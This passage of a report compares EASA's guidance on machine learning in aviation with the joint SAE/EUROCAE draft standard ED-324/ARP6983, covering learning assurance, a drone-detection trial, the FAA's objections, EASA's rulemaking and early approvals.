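The results on data were similar. The consortium reviewed over 80 references and identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. None of the methods it tested could isolate even a few of those factors, and all of them needed expert interpretation. Some were useful for tables and images, but the experiments on speech data were not helpful. The consortium recommends using the ODD to specify the data beforehand and the trained model's behaviour to find gaps afterwards. The W-shaped process already covers both, under DM-07 and DM-08, but deciding when a data set is complete enough still requires judgement.

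Formal methods can prove robustness mathematically, but usually only locally. For example, a tool might prove that no brightness change below a certain size will stop the network from detecting the runway in one particular image. That proof doesn't apply to other images, and checking every possible image is infeasible except for models with few inputs. Statistical tests can cover a wider range of inputs, but only by sampling. The consortium advises combining formal methods with statistical tests. It considers field trials and expert review possible for low-criticality applications, where less confidence in the result may be acceptable.

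## Where the joint standard and EASA's guidance agree and differ

Like EASA's guidance, the joint committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is built on learning assurance, a W-shaped process and the machine learning constituent. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee also drew on work from outside aviation regulation, including a University of York method for autonomous systems and UL 4600, a US safety standard for self-driving vehicles.

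The draft standard is narrower in scope than EASA's concept papers. In August 2025, the committee described the draft's seventh version to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue will apply to aircraft, with or without a crew, and to air traffic systems. It will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and stay fixed in service. The highest permitted assurance level is C, or its equivalent on the scales for air traffic software.

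The committee classifies AI techniques in a separate document, the taxonomy AIR6987/ER-027, which SAE International issued in December 2024. It is 25 pages long and contains no objectives.

### Two places for a constituent

Draft 7 defines the machine learning constituent as "a single entity for assurance purposes", much as EASA does. System engineers write requirements for it as they would for any other part of the system, and the new process applies inside the constituent.

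A constituent can contain several items of software or hardware (category 1). In a traffic detector, one item might be the program that cuts images into tiles, and another might be the neural network on its graphics processor. A constituent can also be part of a single item (category 2), such as a small network inside an otherwise conventional flight management program.

The second possibility seems to have been added later. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) quotes an earlier definition that mentions only whole items. Under that wording, the developer of the flight management program might have had to either treat the whole program as machine learning or split the network off.

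### The life cycle and the hand-over

Developers first define the constituent's requirements and logical architecture. They then manage the data, and design and train the model. Alongside this work, ML validation checks whether the requirements are correct and complete, and ML verification checks whether the data sets, the processing and the trained model meet them. This use of "validation" comes from aviation and is unrelated to the validation set in machine learning.

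In the interim version of the draft that Belcaid and colleagues describe, developers next turn the trained model into one or more "item descriptions", from which other engineers can build it. DO-178C then applies to the software and DO-254 to the electronic hardware, and the committee changes neither standard. An item description can serve much the same purpose as the detailed requirements of ordinary software, because a reviewer can trace code back to it. Learning assurance has to cover the remaining step, from the system requirement to the weights in the description.

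Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers cannot verify item by item whether the implemented model still behaves like the trained one, so they have to check this after integration. For instance, the program that resizes the images and the program that runs the network could each pass its own tests even though small rounding differences between them change what the network detects. Aviation already has a similar intermediate layer in ED-124/DO-297, the guidance for computers that several aircraft functions share.

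### A trial on drone detection

Belcaid and colleagues applied the draft, together with EASA's guidance, to a ground system that uses a radar and a camera to find drones over sensitive sites. They began with an ODD that specified drones between half a metre and one metre in size, in towns or countryside, between 6 am and 10 pm. They translated this into conditions on the images, such as objects of 20 to 400 square pixels that could appear anywhere in the picture.

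EASA's guidance and the draft standard both required the team to identify edge cases, which the data must include, and outliers, which the ODD must exclude. A drone painted green to blend into the grass was an edge case. Distant helicopters were outliers because they look like drones. The team could make helicopters rarer in the data by forbidding installation near airports.

The team compared the data with the ODD and found a serious bias. In 70% of cases, the object was in a narrow area at the centre of the image, so a network might have learned to look only there. The team moved objects and changed backgrounds and brightness, which more than tripled the number of images.

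Belcaid and colleagues divided the data into training, validation and test sets after making these changes. Unless every version of an original image went into the same set, the test would have included near copies of training images and overstated the network's performance. They call their process partial, and no regulator had to accept the result. The trial is still evidence that a team can follow both documents without contradiction, at least for the ODD and the data.

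### Point by point

| Subject | EASA's concept papers | Draft ED-324/ARP6983, first issue |
|---|---|---|
| Core method | Learning assurance, W shape, constituent | The same |
| Techniques | Supervised and unsupervised learning; proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Supervised learning only |
| Learning in service | Excluded | Excluded |
| Highest assurance level | C for supervised learning, D for unsupervised (Issue 2) | C |
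| Human factors | A full building block | Out of scope |
| Information security | Objectives on attacks specific to machine learning | Out of scope |
| Explainability | Separate objectives for engineers and end users | No separate process in the published outline |
| Ethics | Eight objectives | No process in the published outline |

The committee named explainability as a concern in 2021 but has not made it one of the main processes in the life cycle. EASA treats explanations for pilots and controllers as part of human factors, which the joint standard leaves out, so the standard probably excludes most of them. Developers might still use saliency maps and similar tools during verification. That would help with EASA's objective on explanations for engineers, but the applicant would have to show separately that the objective is met.

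The joint standard does not cover ethics, and the committee's list of exclusions does not mention it. EASA has less freedom to leave ethics out, because several of its ethics objectives correspond to legal requirements. Waller links them to the EU AI Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. An applicant could therefore comply fully with ED-324/ARP6983 and still have to complete an ethics assessment, a security assessment and most of the human factors work for EASA.

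SAE Update (2024) reports that at the committee's plenary in Brazil in December 2023, members presented a mapping from the draft of EASA's Issue 2 to the objectives in draft 5B of the standard. The mapping shows that the committee was working towards alignment, but the magazine does not report how many objectives matched, so it is unclear how close the committee had come.

An earlier comparison, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022), scored seven other publications by how much of the committee's own list of learning assurance objectives each one covered. The seven included EASA's concept paper, the York method and UL 4600. Only three covered more than half of the list.

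This comparison is weak evidence of which publication is best. Kaakai now co-chairs the committee, and a list of learning assurance objectives doesn't count guidance on ethics or human-AI teaming. The comparison also predates EASA's Issue 2. It supports the committee's claim that no existing text could simply have served as the standard, although the committee chose the criteria.

### What the regulators want from it

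As written, the draft meets two of EASA's three conditions for recognising it, because it applies to both aircraft and air traffic systems and covers the machine learning constituent from requirements to finished hardware. The third condition, that it reflect a wide enough range of industry practice, is harder to judge because the committee's report on use cases is not due until after the standard.

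The FAA's objection concerns the approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it finds too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on the model they deploy. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- **Precision:** how closely outputs agree with the expected answers in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its ODD, and what it does outside.
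- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of error in use.
- **Confidence:** a quantitative assessment of how good an output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data covers the valid range of inputs.

The objection has some force, because a team could document every step of its data collection and still produce a poor detector. But the FAA's measurements also depend on process. A 2% error rate means little unless the test images represent flight conditions and weren't used in training, and an inspector can't establish either by examining the finished model.

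Speaking for the committee at an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE described the standard as performance-based, with system-level requirements for performance, data quality and process. They said that a model in service is ordinary software that is either correct or not, so a detector that must find 95% of aircraft is correct if it finds 95%.

They also called safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is true only if developers set a threshold for each condition that matters to safety, because an average can hide failures in specific conditions, such as when the sun is low.

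The committee's remaining argument is that the standard is cautious. Engineers must still assess the hazards of each function, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for an assurance level above C. The number of objectives and the amount of evidence depend on the effect of a failure. The existing system standards stay the same, so the committee is adding a method only where it believes one is missing.

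Because of this disagreement, a company that sells in both markets might have to prepare separate evidence for EASA and the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost could rule out machine learning altogether. They want both authorities to recognise the standard, as both did with DO-178C, and to run joint pilot projects. Until then, they advise companies to build components that can satisfy whichever authority is stricter. All three work for manufacturers that would benefit from a single process, but duplicate certification would indeed add costs.

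### A moving publication date

In 2024, Belcaid and colleagues expected the first public version of the joint standard in the second quarter of 2025. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from 1 August to mid-September. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

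The standard missed the June 2025 date that Belcaid and colleagues expected. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and no published version had appeared by early December. If the committee meets that target, the standard will be about eighteen months later than they expected.

EUROCAE also lists reports on human factors and information security, planned for the end of 2026. These reports assess concerns, so they are unlikely to supply the missing objectives. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are planned for June 2027, as is supporting information for the standard. The committee intends to cover more techniques in a second issue of the standard, but EASA has already published draft guidance on some of them.

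### NPA 2025-07 and the AI Act

EASA began work on rules before the joint standard was finished. Its rulemaking task, RMT.0742, responds to the AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI across the EU economy. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety law so that future aviation rules take those requirements into account. EASA can therefore apply them through the existing aviation certification system.

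EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, use Issue 2 of the concept paper as the basis and divide the work into four parts. EASA first drafts a general framework, then general means of compliance and guidance. It next adapts the rules for the domains that Article 108 covers, and finally the rules for other domains, such as aerodromes. The list of legislation to amend has 17 entries, including ones on airworthiness, pilot licensing, drones and ground handling.

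EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Judging by its title, as given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it contains detailed specifications with associated means of compliance and guidance material. EASA adopts detailed specifications itself, but not implementing rules. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2.

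EASA told the training publisher Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system could be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service (*Navigating the Runway*). Developers could still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. These limits are close to those in the draft standard, which should make it easier for EASA to use the standard later.

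The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to a more basic part of the framework. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. EASA's Level 2 allows AI such authority, although the user can always intervene. ED-324/ARP6983 would not settle this dispute because it doesn't cover human factors.

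ED-324/ARP6983 was unfinished in November 2025, so EASA could not recognise it then. EASA could still cite the standard in the means of compliance when it completes the first proposal, in the second proposal, or later.

EASA's slow rulemaking may allow it to cite a finished joint standard if the committee publishes by the end of 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month comment period, but comments did not close until March 2026. In September, EASA's website still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments, according to Ryan. The second proposal, which will connect the general framework to the rules for each domain, was also still to come.

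### Approvals in the meantime

EASA handles current projects one at a time, through special conditions based on the concept papers. It also uses certification review items to record how it and the applicant will resolve a particular issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has done this for several aircraft manufacturers and equipment suppliers, but no formal approval was publicly known by early December 2026.

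The FAA uses a similar document, called an issue paper, and has agreed on one with Collins Aerospace for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function because the pilot makes the decision and a failure would have only minor effects, which puts it at Level D.

Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the requirements for several types of equipment. The FAA did not lower the assurance level just because the network was one part of a larger program. An issue paper settles how a company may show compliance, but the company must still show it before selling the equipment.
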